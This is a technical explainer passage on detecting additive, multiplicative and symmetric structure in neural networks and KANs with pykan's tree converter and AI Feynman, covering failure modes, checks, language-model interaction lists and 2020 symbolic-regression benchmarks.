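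Gradient data doesn't always help. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks in which the first layer stays random and only the second is trained. Gradient data helped mainly when the network had few parameters relative to the data. In very large networks, it improved the predicted gradients only slightly and made the predicted values worse. Networks in which every layer is trained may behave differently. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), the weights must be chosen carefully because Sobolev training can reduce accuracy, and the extra derivatives slow training.

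Sobolev training also requires derivatives as training data, which a table of measurements doesn't contain. If the source is a formula or a smooth program that can be differentiated repeatedly, pykan can test it directly, without a network. Sobolev training is therefore most useful when the source provides some derivatives but can't be differentiated repeatedly, for example a simulation that returns gradients but not second derivatives.

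If one can evaluate the source at nearby points, finite differences can give approximate gradients. *Enhancing finite-difference based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning* (2025) shows that training on these gradients amounts to penalizing the model's curvature when the model fits all the points exactly. The penalty should reduce ripples, but if it is too strong, it could also flatten a real interaction.

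### Why piecewise linear networks look additive

In a network of rectified linear units, a small enough change in the inputs around almost any point doesn't switch any unit on or off. The network then only takes weighted sums and adds constants, so it is linear there and its Hessian is zero. Inputs interact only at the creases where a unit switches, and a random sample point almost never falls on one.

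Two such units can compute |x₁ + x₂|, one for positive sums and one for negative sums. This function isn't additive. It is 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the rectangle test gives 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 at (1, 1) instead of 2. Yet the Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and `test_separability` accepts the function as a sum. `test_separability` would also accept any other network of rectified linear units, with any grouping of the inputs.

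The test for products makes the opposite error. When all second derivatives are zero, the log-Hessian entry for two inputs is −f₁f₂/f². For a network that has learned x₁·x₂ on [−1, 1] almost perfectly, the score is about 1.8, far above the threshold. pykan therefore accepts the product as a sum and rejects it as a product.

Every group also passes the symmetry test, so the first pass puts all the inputs into one group. Unless some slopes are exactly zero, `plot_tree` then usually draws a single plus sign joined to every input, whatever the network has learned. `detect_separability` instead gets scores that are all zero and a residual of 0/0, and it stops with an error because no grouping qualifies.

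Udrescu and colleagues warn against using rectified linear units in networks that will undergo derivative-based tests, and they used tanh in their own. If retraining on the original data isn't possible, one can fit a smooth network to the outputs of the piecewise linear one, which can label as many new points as needed within the range of its training data. The rectangle test still works on the piecewise linear network itself.

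KANs can have a milder form of this problem. The third derivative of a cubic spline is constant between grid points and jumps at them. The test for generalized separability needs third derivatives, so in a KAN built from cubic splines it is less reliable than the symmetry test, which needs only second derivatives.

### The size of the output

`test_separability` compares its scores with a fixed threshold, so its result for sums depends on the unit of the output. For c·x₁·x₂, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the Hessian entry is c and the score is about c/3. The function therefore counts as additive when c is below 0.03 at the default threshold of 0.01, or below 0.3 at the threshold of 0.1 that `plot_tree` uses.

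The error doesn't show in a drawing of this function because the test for products also succeeds and "Mul" overwrites "Add". It becomes visible with c·(x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂), which is neither a sum nor a product. With c = 1, the score for sums is about 0.33 and pykan correctly labels the root "GS". With c = 0.2, the score is about 0.07 and the label changes to "Add", although only the unit of the output has changed.

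Only the "add" part of the tree can change in this way. Multiplying f by c adds a constant to log|f| and leaves ratios of slopes and the direction of the gradient unchanged. The tests for products, generalized separability and generalized symmetry therefore give the same results at any output scale, apart from rounding.

`detect_separability` is less likely to report a false sum because its residual is a proportion of the total score. For c·x₁·x₂ with any non-zero c, separating x₁ from x₂ leaves 100 per cent of the total outside the clusters, so `detect_separability` rejects the split. It can still miss a valid split when the output is small. For 0.01·(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆), every score is below 0.01, so the clustering treats all the inputs as equally unrelated and may never try the right groups.

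Dividing the output by its standard deviation before testing solves both problems. The standard deviation of c·x₁·x₂ is c/3, so the rescaled score is 1 for any positive c, and a threshold of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of the output's typical variation.

The score S, which Udrescu and colleagues use for rescaled sums, needs no such correction, because it equals 1 for c·x₁·x₂ with any non-zero c. But strong curvature along the inputs can make S small even when the inputs interact. For 100x₁² + 100x₂² + x₁x₂, S is 0.000025, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss the interaction even in exact data.

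### Unreliable sample points

The test for products is unreliable where f is close to zero. Suppose a network has learned x₁·x₂ + δ instead of x₁·x₂, where δ is a small constant error. The log-Hessian entry should be zero but is

δ / (x₁x₂ + δ)².

With both inputs uniform on [−1, 1], half of the products are smaller than 0.19 in absolute value, and the score is about 9.5δ. An error of 0.001 is enough to make a true product fail at the default threshold. With both inputs between 1 and 3, where f stays away from zero, δ would have to be about 0.5 for a true product to fail.

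If the test for products fails but the ratio test for generalized separability passes, such a constant may be the cause. One can then leave out the points where f is small, or remove the constant using Deng and colleagues' rectangle formula.

The symmetry test has the same difficulty where the gradient is close to zero, since a small error can then change its direction a lot. For (x₁² + x₂²)², the gradient has length 4r³, where r is the distance from the origin. An error of 0.01 in the gradient turns its direction by at most 0.14 degrees at r = 1, but can turn it by 18 degrees at r = 0.2. Leaving out the points with the shortest gradients helps, as long as enough points remain to cover the region.

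Some networks have small gradients over most of their range. For example, a classifier that ends by squeezing its output between 0 and 1 has small gradients wherever that output is close to 0 or 1. Testing the value just before that last step avoids the problem. The modules stay the same, because applying a strictly increasing function to the output doesn't change which inputs act together.

An input that has no effect on f causes trouble everywhere, because its learned slope consists only of error. The simplest remedy is to remove such inputs before building the tree. pykan's `prune_input` function does this using a score for how much each input contributes to a KAN's output. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of a function of 100 inputs, Σ xᵢ²/2ⁱ with i from 0 to 99. After training, only the first five inputs had scores that stood out, and pykan kept only those inputs.

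Sample points can also lie outside the region that the training data cover. Udrescu and colleagues note that a network can become quite inaccurate where data are sparse or where it has to extrapolate. Drawing the sample from a box is risky if the training inputs were correlated, because the data may fill only a narrow band of the box. One can run the tests on the training inputs and again on points from the box. If the trees differ, the one from the training inputs is more credible. However, if the band is very narrow, even that tree may depend on how the network happened to extrapolate beyond the band, because little data constrains the network's slopes across it.

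### Noise hides structure, underfitting can invent it

Udrescu and colleagues argue that fitting noise generally makes a function look less modular. Random errors in the data are unlikely to form a sum of separate functions, so a network that fits them gains false interactions between variables. Overfitting is therefore more likely to make the method miss a formula than find a spurious one.

Underfitting has the opposite effect and makes the tree show structure that the true function lacks. In the simplest case, a network that has learned only a linear trend passes every test for sums and symmetry, because a linear function is additive in all its inputs and every group of inputs is a module. *KAN 2.0* also shows trees from early in training with more separability than the true function has.

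The larger a network's error, the larger the interaction it could have missed. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the root-mean-square size of c·x₁·x₂ is c times the product of the two standard deviations, which is exactly pykan's score for the pair. So a network whose error is larger than the threshold could leave out an interaction that should fail the test and still fit the data about equally well. For x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ on [−1, 1], the interaction has a size of 0.033. If a network with an error of 0.05 passes the test for sums, the pass is no evidence that the data lack an interaction. A pass is much more informative if the error is 0.001.

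Stopping training early, penalising curvature and using a smaller network all reduce false interactions caused by noise, but they can also remove real interactions and so produce false splits. A split that remains as further training lowers the validation error is more credible than one that disappears.

### Choosing candidates without an error threshold

A fixed error threshold is hard to set because the right value depends on the noise and on the network's accuracy. AI Feynman 2.0 keeps a set of candidate formulas and discards one only if another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier.

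The program measures a formula's complexity and inaccuracy in bits. A formula that uses n different symbols k times in total takes k·log₂ n bits, plus the bits for its constants. Kinetic energy written as m × v × v / 2 uses four different symbols (m, v, × and /) six times in total, which takes 12 bits. The constant 2 takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for a total of 13.6. Inaccuracy is the average number of bits needed to write down the errors, to a precision of about 10⁻⁹. Halving every error lowers this average by about one bit. An error 1,000 times larger than usual needs only about 10 extra bits, whereas its square is a million times larger.

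From data on relativistic kinetic energy, Udrescu and colleagues obtained a frontier of four formulas, including ½mv² and Einstein's exact expression. Both are on the frontier because ½mv² is simpler and Einstein's expression is more accurate. A program with a single error threshold would have to either reject ½mv² or risk stopping at it before finding the exact expression.

In tests, the new program recovered 73 of 100 physics equations with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the output. It typically tolerated 10 to 1,000 times as much noise as its predecessor. But the two programs differ in several ways besides the selection rule, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to that rule. The new program also still uses a fixed threshold of 0.1 for S.

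This kind of selection can also choose a formula that is too simple. More noise makes the exact formula less accurate, until it no longer improves on simpler approximations. Errors in the learned function can have the same effect. When Udrescu and colleagues searched for the density of an electron in a hydrogen atom, the program selected cos(cos θ) instead of the correct cos² θ. The two differ by at most about 0.02 after shifting and rescaling, and the estimate of the density wasn't accurate enough to justify the longer formula.

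The rule compares formulas, but one could adapt it to trees by training a model in the shape of each tree. The model's number of parameters would measure complexity, and its error on held-out data would measure accuracy.

### Checking a tree

The following checks are ordered from the easiest to interpret to the most demanding. They assume a smooth network, a sample within the training data and no irrelevant inputs.

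1. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare the scores as well as the trees. *KAN 2.0* warns that its trees can depend on the seed. If the networks fit equally well but give different trees, the data may not determine the structure, for example because some inputs are functions of others. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks with the same design can share the same error, as networks of rectified linear units do.

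2. Vary the thresholds for symmetry and separability separately, by a factor of ten in each direction. The first controls the groups and the second only the labels. A tree is more credible if it stays the same over a wide range. In the exact six-input example in *Interprebility 5*, every real interaction scores above 0.31 and every other pair scores zero, so any threshold in between gives the same groups. If a network's scores have no such gap, no choice of threshold is clearly right.

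3. Multiply the output by 10 and by 0.1, and draw the tree again. Only the label "Add" should depend on this. If it does, divide the output by its standard deviation and judge the score on that scale.

4. Test planted formulas, whose structure is known. To check a tree in which x₂ and x₃ combine before x₁ joins them, one could use x₁·(x₂ + x₃), which has that tree, and x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁, which has no modules of two inputs. First run the converter on the exact formulas. A wrong tree at this stage points to the search or the thresholds. Then generate data from each formula with the real inputs and a similar amount of noise, train the same kind of network and run the converter again. Any new errors come from learning. The interactions in the planted formulas should be about as strong as the ones in doubt, since a strong interaction is easy to detect even with a poor network.

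5. Train a model that can only represent functions with the proposed tree, and compare its error with that of an unrestricted model on data that played no part in training either model or in choosing the tree. In pykan, the `module` method can build such a model by removing connections between groups. For a rescaled sum of two inputs, Udrescu and colleagues train a network of the form F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)), though they use it to find the three functions when their first method fails.

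The last comparison is the most informative because it uses only values, so errors in the derivatives can't affect it directly. If the restricted model is about as accurate, the tree is adequate at that level of error. If it is clearly worse with every seed, the tree probably excludes a real interaction, although the restricted model may also be harder to train. For x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂, a model restricted to sums has an error of at least 0.033, which is easy to detect if the unrestricted model's error is 0.01. If the unrestricted error is 0.05, the restriction would raise the total only to about 0.06, assuming the two errors are independent, and the difference could be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

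*KAN 2.0* uses the same kind of comparison to choose between inputs. For the relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), the network could use both β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). A model with only β reached a test error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, while one with only γ reached 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. This favours γ but doesn't show that β is wrong, because m₀ times a suitable function of β is also an exact answer. That function is harder to fit than a straight line in γ.

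A flat tree always passes this check, because it places no restriction on the model. To look for a module that the converter missed, one has to propose a finer tree, train a model with that structure and see whether the error stays the same.

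## What the trees show about formulas, KANs and MLPs

*KAN 2.0* tries the tree converter on two functions with known trees:

f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

f = sin(x₁) / √(x₂² + x₃²)

The converter draws the correct trees from the exact formulas. The first tree has the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, with a sum at the root. The second joins the pair {x₂, x₃} to x₁ with a product. The paper then trains a KAN and an MLP on each function and draws each network's tree at several points during training. With enough training, both networks give the correct tree for both functions.

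### Trees during training

On the first function, both networks gained structure gradually. Their intermediate trees differed, but both ended with the two pairs under a sum. On the second function, both networks started with too much structure. Their early trees showed a product of three functions, one for each input. In later trees, x₂ and x₃ combined before x₁ joined them. The KAN also passed through an intermediate tree that the MLP didn't.

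The network loses structure as it learns the second function, because every pair of inputs is a module in a product of three one-variable functions, but only {x₂, x₃} is in sin(x₁)/r. *KAN 2.0* attributes this to the network reaching a point where it can't reduce its error any further without giving up the extra symmetry. One can estimate when this happens. With x₂ and x₃ uniform between 1 and 3, the best product of a function of x₂ and a function of x₃ differs from 1/r by about 4 per cent of the typical size of 1/r, so a network with an error of 10 per cent could still be a product of three functions.

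The same reasoning doesn't work for the first function. With its inputs uniform on [−1, 1], a sum of four one-variable functions accounts for 93 per cent of its variance. If a network learned this sum first, every pair of inputs would start as a module and the network would then lose structure, but *KAN 2.0* describes the opposite. This is possibly because a network's random initial weights mix the inputs, so its earliest trees may depend more on those weights than on the target. The two histories don't support a general rule about whether networks start with too much structure or too little.

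The early product may also be partly an artefact of the labels. A network whose output is still close to a non-zero constant passes the tests for both sums and products, so `plot_tree` labels it "Mul". With x₂ and x₃ between 1 and 3, even the exact 1/r would pass as a product at `plot_tree`'s threshold, because its score for the pair is only about 0.04. Knowing the network's error when each tree was drawn would help to distinguish a learned product from an output that is still almost constant.

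*KAN 2.0* shows only four histories, one for each network on each function, and doesn't state the number of runs or the training settings. Its warning that trees can depend on the seed and the thresholds applies especially to the KAN's extra stage. If KANs and MLPs both passed through that stage in half of all runs, a single run of each would show it in the KAN alone a quarter of the time. A short stage can also be missed if it falls between two of the points at which the trees were drawn.

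There seems to be no published replication with more functions or more seeds. Later work has used the tests for other purposes. For example, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez use them to simplify a problem before training KANs on it, and don't track how the structure changes during training.

### One function, several circuits

The KAN and the MLP can have the same tree even if they compute the function in different ways, because the tree doesn't depend on their internal circuits.

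Multiplication is the simplest example. In *KAN 2.0*, a KAN without multiplication nodes learns xy with two addition nodes, one for x + y and one for x − y:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, the squares are 25 and 1, and a quarter of their difference is 6. A KAN with multiplication nodes needs only one of them, and all its learned one-variable functions are straight lines. The paper also gives a construction from logarithms, which works for negative inputs if the constant c is large enough:

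xy = exp(log(x + c) + log(y + c)) − c(x + y) − c².

All three circuits have the same tree, with two leaves and a product at the root.

The circuits behave differently when someone removes a part. Without the node for x − y, the first network computes (x + y)²/4, a rescaled sum instead of a product, which is 6.25 at (3, 2). Without its multiplication node, the second network has a constant output. One can't predict either result from the tree of the intact function. Learning about the circuit requires looking inside the network, for example by applying the same tests to a hidden node as a function of the inputs. Both hidden nodes in the first network are sums, so the product appears only at the output, while the hidden node in the second is already a product.

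Circuits that look almost identical can also have different trees. Changing one sign in the first network gives

((x + y)² + (x − y)²) / 4 = (x² + y²) / 2.

Every connection is as strong as before, but the root of the tree is now a sum.

### One task, several functions

Two networks can also perform the same task with different functions, and then their trees can differ. *KAN 2.0* trains KANs to find a conserved quantity of a two-dimensional harmonic oscillator, such as a ball on a spring that can move in a plane. The inputs are the position (x, y) and the momentum (pₓ, p_y). Training penalises any change in the network's output as the ball moves, but doesn't specify which conserved quantity to find. Three random seeds gave three different ones:

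- ½(x² + pₓ²), the energy of the motion along x
- ½(y² + p_y²), the energy of the motion along y
- x·p_y − y·pₓ, the angular momentum

The tree for the first has only the leaves x and pₓ, because the other two inputs have no effect. The tree for the angular momentum uses all four inputs and pairs each position with the momentum along the other axis. A tree would therefore show which kind of quantity a network had learned before anyone wrote down its formula.

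Some differences between solutions don't affect the tree. In another experiment, *KAN 2.0* looks for a change of the time coordinate that simplifies the description of space around a black hole. The change depends only on the distance r from the centre and can have either sign. An MLP learned a smooth curve with a loss of about 10⁻⁸. A KAN learned a curve that switches sign at one distance, where the error spiked and kept the loss at about 10⁻³. Both networks have a single input, so both trees are a single leaf.

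### Moving neurons to reveal structure in the weights

Another approach is to look for structure in the network's connections. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives every neuron a position and trains the network to have few, short connections. It also swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, whenever this reduces the total length of the connections, weighted by their strength. This brings strongly connected neurons close together, so groups of them become visible in a drawing of the network. A swap leaves the network's function unchanged, so it can't change the tree.

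Swaps are useful because gradual training can get stuck. According to *Growing Brains* (2023), a network that already performs well but has long connections would hardly change without swaps. The paper applies the method to recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another. After training on cognitive tasks, the hidden neurons formed modules that were distinct in both position and function. The training rewarded short connections, so this result doesn't show that networks become modular without that reward.

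The `auto_swap` method in pykan uses only the swaps, on a network that is already trained. *KAN 2.0* tests it on two tasks with binary inputs. In multitask parity, the network receives ten bits and produces five outputs, each the exclusive-or of a different pair of bits. In hierarchical majority voting, it receives nine bits in three groups of three, and the output is the majority of the three groups' majority values.

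| Task | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask parity | Swapping reveals the modules, which are simpler than the MLP's | Swapping reveals the modules |
| Hierarchical majority voting | The groups are visible before swapping, and the diagram is tidier afterwards | The first layer's weights suggest which inputs interact, but the overall structure stays unclear |

The MLP learned the votes even though its diagram is unclear. *Interpretability 10A*, a pykan tutorial, trains a KAN with two hidden layers of 10 nodes and an MLP with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on the voting task, using a single seed. The data set contains all 512 possible inputs, and both networks reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test data. So the two networks compute the same function of the nine bits when their outputs are rounded to 0 or 1.

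The tutorial also doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. It penalises the connections of the two networks in different ways and with different strengths, and it removes weak nodes from the KAN but not from the MLP. A different penalty might have produced a clearer MLP.

If the inputs in A feed one cluster of neurons, the remaining inputs feed a separate cluster, and the output adds the results of the two, the function is additively separable. But a network can also compute an additively separable function without having separate clusters. The circuit for (x² + y²)/2 above is an example, because both of its hidden nodes use both inputs. Swapping those nodes can't separate x from y, since each node would keep its connections to both.

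### The tree of a voting function

The voting task has an obvious hierarchy, but the definition of a module needs a small change to describe it. Any group of bits trivially acts through a single number, because one number can encode all the group's settings. For example, the numbers from 0 to 7 can encode the eight settings of three bits. A useful definition therefore has to limit how many values the number can take.

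Two settings of a group of inputs are equivalent if replacing one with the other leaves the output unchanged for all values of the other inputs. If the group's settings fall into only two equivalence classes, the group affects the output through a single bit. Robert Ashenhurst used this criterion in the 1950s to break switching circuits into smaller parts.

In the voting task, the eight settings of {x₁, x₂, x₃} fall into two classes, four with a majority of ones and four with a majority of zeros. The four settings of {x₁, x₂} fall into three classes, depending on whether both bits are 0, both are 1, or they differ, in which case x₃ decides the vote. So each group of three is a module, but no pair is. The tree has three branches at the root, with three leaves on each.

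The tree converter would probably miss this tree even in a smooth network that had learned the votes perfectly. The simplest smooth version of a three-way vote is

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

The ratio of the slopes of the majority vote along x₁ and x₂ is (x₂ + x₃ − 2x₂x₃)/(x₁ + x₃ − 2x₁x₃), which depends on x₃. When three such votes feed into a fourth, no pair of inputs passes the symmetry test, so pykan would join all nine inputs at the root. The function for this task does have a hierarchy, and the diagram of the KAN's connections shows it, but the converter can't find it.

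Multitask parity poses a different difficulty. Each output needs its own tree, and the eight inputs that don't affect that output would have to be removed first. The rearranged network shows whether the outputs share any neurons, but five separate trees would not.

### Many inputs, tokens and outputs

In *KAN 2.0*, the trained networks shown as trees have three or four inputs. The eight-variable tree in *Interprebility 5* comes from an exact formula evaluated at 100 random points. Both are very different from a large language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it.

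The first obstacle is the number of inputs. Such a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. With 1,000 tokens in the prompt and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, the model has about 4 million inputs, and a Hessian at a single point has about 17 trillion entries. Treating each token as one leaf reduces this to 499,500 pairs of tokens, but the search for modules still has to consider larger groups. The tree may also be flat, because a word's effect often depends on the words around it.

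Tokens are also discrete. One can differentiate the model with respect to an embedding, but the points between two tokens' embeddings don't correspond to any text. The rectangle test avoids this by comparing the model's outputs on the original text, with one token replaced, with another replaced, and with both replaced. However, many replacements produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the result applies only to the replacements tested.

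The third obstacle is the number of outputs. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so we have to choose which quantity to decompose. The probabilities are a poor choice, because the model makes them add up to 1 by dividing by a total that depends on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose each token's score is a sum of a part that depends on group A and a part that depends on group B. If there are more than two possible tokens, the probability of one token is generally not a rescaled sum of such parts. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is simpler, because the total cancels and leaves the difference between their scores, which is still such a sum. But it describes only the model's preference between those two tokens.

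A KAN would not remove these obstacles. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that as a KAN grows, its combined output becomes harder to understand, even if each learned function is interpretable on its own. It lists larger problems as future work.

### Interaction lists for language models

Research on language models has gone further with a different kind of output. *SPEX* (2025) looks for interactions between the parts of one particular input, such as the words of a prompt. Each part i has a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is hidden. The model's output is then a function of n bits, which one can write as

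f(m) = Σ F(S) · Π χᵢ, with χᵢ = 1 − 2mᵢ,

where the sum runs over all sets S of parts, and the product runs over the parts i in S. This is the Boolean Fourier transform. Each coefficient F(S) measures a joint effect of the parts in S. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to compute directly, so *SPEX* assumes that most are close to zero and looks for the large ones. The result is a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the model's output for this input.

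*ProxySPEX* (2025) measures how many coefficients an explanation needs. It takes surrogates that account for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the output, keeps only their largest coefficients, and checks how well they still match the model. About 200 coefficients often did about as well as a much larger set, both in sentiment classification (256 to 512 parts per input) and in image captioning (60 to 85 parts). By comparison, an input with 256 parts has 32,640 possible coefficients for pairs alone.

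The choice of transform affects how much errors in the outputs are amplified. The rectangle test measures an "AND" interaction, the extra effect of two parts being present together. An AND interaction among ten parts combines 1,024 outputs with alternating signs. If their errors are independent, the result has about 32 times the error of a single output, compared with twice for a rectangle. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the outputs, not a sum, so its error is no larger than that of a single output. *SPEX* makes this argument for the Fourier form and notes that AND interactions can still be calculated from the surrogate afterwards.

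A list of interactions and a tree answer different questions. Take the function (m₁ + m₂)·(m₃ + m₄). Its Fourier form is

1 − ½(χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₃ + χ₄) + ¼(χ₁χ₃ + χ₁χ₄ + χ₂χ₃ + χ₂χ₄).

The list contains the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, because each part of one factor interacts with each part of the other. The tree contains {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the two pairs missing from the list. Parts 1 and 2 don't interact, but the tree groups them because they act only through their sum.

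Additive separability is easier to read from a list. If no set in the list contains parts from both A and B, the surrogate is a sum of a function of A and a function of B. The sets can also overlap, so one part can belong to several interactions, which a tree with one leaf per input can't represent. This suits language, where the same word may affect the meaning of several others. But the list describes only what happens when parts of one input are hidden, so a different prompt needs a new list. The tree of a physics formula, by contrast, holds throughout the region sampled.

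In principle, one could build a tree from such a list, because the surrogate is a polynomial in the masks and can be differentiated exactly to test for generalized symmetry. In the example, the slopes along m₁ and m₂ are both m₃ + m₄, so the test would correctly group parts 1 and 2. But shortening the list can destroy a module. If an error pushes the coefficient of {1, 4} below the cutoff while the other three pairs stay in, the ratio of those slopes depends on m₄, and {1, 2} no longer passes the test. There seems to be no published example of a tree obtained from a language model this way.

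## Using the tree to recover a formula

Once a tree shows how the inputs combine, a program can search for the formula one node at a time. This shortens the search because each node needs a shorter formula, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. If the program writes formulas as strings using an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10¹⁶ strings of length 16 but only 10⁹ of length nine.

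Udrescu and Tegmark report that AI Feynman failed to recover one equation because it missed a split. The equation gives the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves, and it reduces to a constant times a²(1 + a)/b⁵. This takes 16 symbols in their notation, and they estimate that a brute-force search would need about two years to find it. The factor that contains a takes six symbols, and the factor that contains b takes nine. AI Feynman did not recognise the product because the fifth power made the output vary so widely that the network's error exceeded the tolerance of the separability test.

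### Turning one table into two

Each part of a split function needs its own table of data, and the original table contains only the combined output. The fitted network fills the gap. Let a₀ and b₀ be the mean values of the two groups A and B. For a sum, f = g(A) + h(B), the program holds one group fixed at a time and computes

y′ = f(a, b₀) = g(a) + h(b₀)

y″ = f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀) = h(b) − h(b₀).

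The constant h(b₀) cancels in y′ + y″, which equals f. For a product, f = g(A)·h(B), the targets are

y′ = f(a, b₀) = g(a)·h(b₀)

y″ = f(a₀, b) / f(a₀, b₀) = h(b)/h(b₀),

and y′·y″ equals f. For example, if f = 3x₁²x₂ and the means are 2 and 1, then y′ = 3x₁² and y″ = 12x₂/12 = x₂. The program treats each target as a new problem. It tries polynomials up to degree four, then a brute-force search, and then the structural tests again if more than one input remains.

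Because the targets come from the network, they contain its errors. For a sum, y′ contains one error and y″ contains two. For a product, the relative errors add up, so if the network is off by 0.1 per cent at both points, y″ can be off by 0.2 per cent. The error in f(a₀, b₀) is harmless because it is the same in every row, so a constant in the formula can absorb it. Errors that vary from row to row are worse because they keep even the correct formula from fitting the targets exactly. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore relax the limit for accepting a formula from 10⁻⁵ to ten times the network's validation error. Given their validation errors, the new limit is 10 to 1,000 times looser, so more wrong formulas can pass.

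AI Feynman uses the network's targets only until it has solved the first part. It then recomputes the second target from the original data, by subtracting the first formula from y or dividing y by it. In the example, dividing the data by 3x₁² gives x₂ with no network error. The first part is critical because if its formula has the wrong shape, the second target still depends on x₁, and no function of x₂ can fit it.

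Merging inputs is safer than splitting because it leaves the outputs unchanged. If x₁ and x₂ affect the function only through h, the program calculates h for every row and replaces the x₁ and x₂ columns with a column of h values.

Merging requires a formula for h. AI Feynman 2.0 tries formulas in order of complexity and scores each by how closely its gradient lines up with the network's. All relabellings of h have the same gradient direction, so the search only has to find the simplest one. For the distance √(x₂² + x₃²), it can stop at x₂² + x₃². An inaccurate network can lead the program to a wrong h, but merging with a correct h adds no error to the data.

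### Adding four velocities

The relativistic sum of four velocities shows how merging works when a program repeats it. In units where the speed of light is 1, the full formula is a fraction with eight terms in the numerator and eight in the denominator. Udrescu and colleagues describe how AI Feynman 2.0 recovered it:

1. The program found that v₁ and v₂ enter only through v₁₂ = (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), and replaced them with v₁₂.
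2. It found that v₁₂ and v₃ enter only through v₁₂₃ = (v₁₂ + v₃)/(1 + v₁₂v₃), and replaced them with v₁₂₃.
3. Only v₁₂₃ and v₄ remained, and a brute-force search found how they combine.

If every velocity is half the speed of light, the successive values are 0.8, 0.929 and 0.976.

Each of these steps needs a formula of eight symbols. Substituting the first formula into the second and the result into the third gives a string of 50 symbols, because v₁₂ and v₁₂₃ each appear twice. With ten possible symbols, it is feasible to search 10⁸ strings three times, but not to search the 10⁵⁰ strings needed to find the whole formula at once. The same procedure could in principle handle any number of velocities, since each step removes one variable.

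The recovered formula can also be simpler than the one that generated the data. One test equation is a sum of four products of x, y, z and square roots such as √(1 − x²). The program returned cos(arccos x + arccos y + arccos z), which is the same function on the range of the data.

### The benchmarks of 2020

The two AI Feynman papers compare their programs with Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas through mutation and recombination.

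| Test set | Eureqa | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures* | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder physics equations | 15% | 90% or 85% | 90% |
| 12 equations chosen for their modular structure | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 10 probability distributions | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The first paper's abstract gives the first program's score on the harder set as 90 per cent, but a table in the second paper gives it as 85, a difference of one equation. The first paper also gives two figures for Eureqa on the main set, 71 per cent in its results and 68 in its conclusions.

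The perfect score on the main set is little evidence of how well decomposition works. Udrescu and Tegmark list the steps that solved each equation, and only about seven of the 100 needed a step based on the network. Dimensional analysis, which uses the physical units of the variables to reduce their number, often left a problem simple enough to solve with a polynomial or a short search. They also adjusted the program to do well on these 100 equations and describe them as a training set. They chose the 20 harder equations after fixing the settings, and about seven of those needed the network.

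Newton's law of gravitation, with nine inputs, is one of the equations that needed the network. Dimensional analysis reduced the nine inputs to six ratios. The program then used the network to find two differences between coordinates, which left four inputs, and to split the function into two factors, one depending on the ratio of the masses and the other on the remaining three inputs. Polynomial fits solved both parts, the second after the program inverted it. When Udrescu and Tegmark switched off dimensional analysis, the program still solved this equation, using the network six times. It solved 93 of the 100 equations without dimensional analysis, which is better evidence for decomposition than the original score, although the polynomial and brute-force searches still contributed.

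On the 12 modular equations, the first AI Feynman solved five, no more than Eureqa, because its list of sums, differences, products and ratios didn't cover enough of their modules. The second version solved all 12 within two hours each, as well as four other equations that the first version had failed to solve. Udrescu and colleagues picked the 12 before testing any of them, but picked them for their modular structure, so the result doesn't indicate how common such structure is. On a different collection, mostly arbitrary combinations of functions, the first version solved 66.7 per cent and Eureqa 48.9. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute the lower score to the lack of symmetries and separability in those formulas.

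Across the 100 equations, the highest noise level at which the second version found the formula was 10 times the first version's for 47 equations, 100 times for 31, 1,000 times for 14 and the same for eight. These factors may understate the improvement, because the tests stopped at a noise level of 0.1, where the second version still found most of the formulas. The two papers' noise scales may also differ slightly, since the first defines noise as a fraction of the typical output and the second gives only a standard deviation.

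### Building a second KAN from the tree

*KAN 2.0* proposes a way to use the tree without generating new targets. Its example is qvB/m, the acceleration of a particle with charge q and mass m moving at speed v across a magnetic field B.

1. Train a KAN that is large enough to fit the data well.
2. Draw its tree, which shows a product of separate functions of q, v, B and m.
3. Build a second KAN with this structure, so that the four inputs stay separate until the network multiplies them, and train it on the same data.
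4. Match each learned one-variable function to a named function, and multiply the results.

The functions of q, v and B should be straight lines through the origin, and the function of m should be proportional to 1/m. Their individual scales aren't fixed, because doubling one factor and halving another leaves the product unchanged, but the scale constants must multiply to 1.

The second KAN learns all the parts together from the original outputs, so errors in the first KAN can lead to the wrong structure but don't affect the second KAN's training data. In AI Feynman, by contrast, the network's errors affect the targets for the first part even when the split is correct. The second KAN is also the kind of restricted model that can check a tree.

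The example illustrates the route but doesn't show that the tree is necessary, because AI Feynman solved an equation of the same form, qvB/p, with dimensional analysis alone. The route would be more useful for a function with several levels, where an unrestricted KAN has many more ways to mix the inputs.

### Formulas from KANs without a tree

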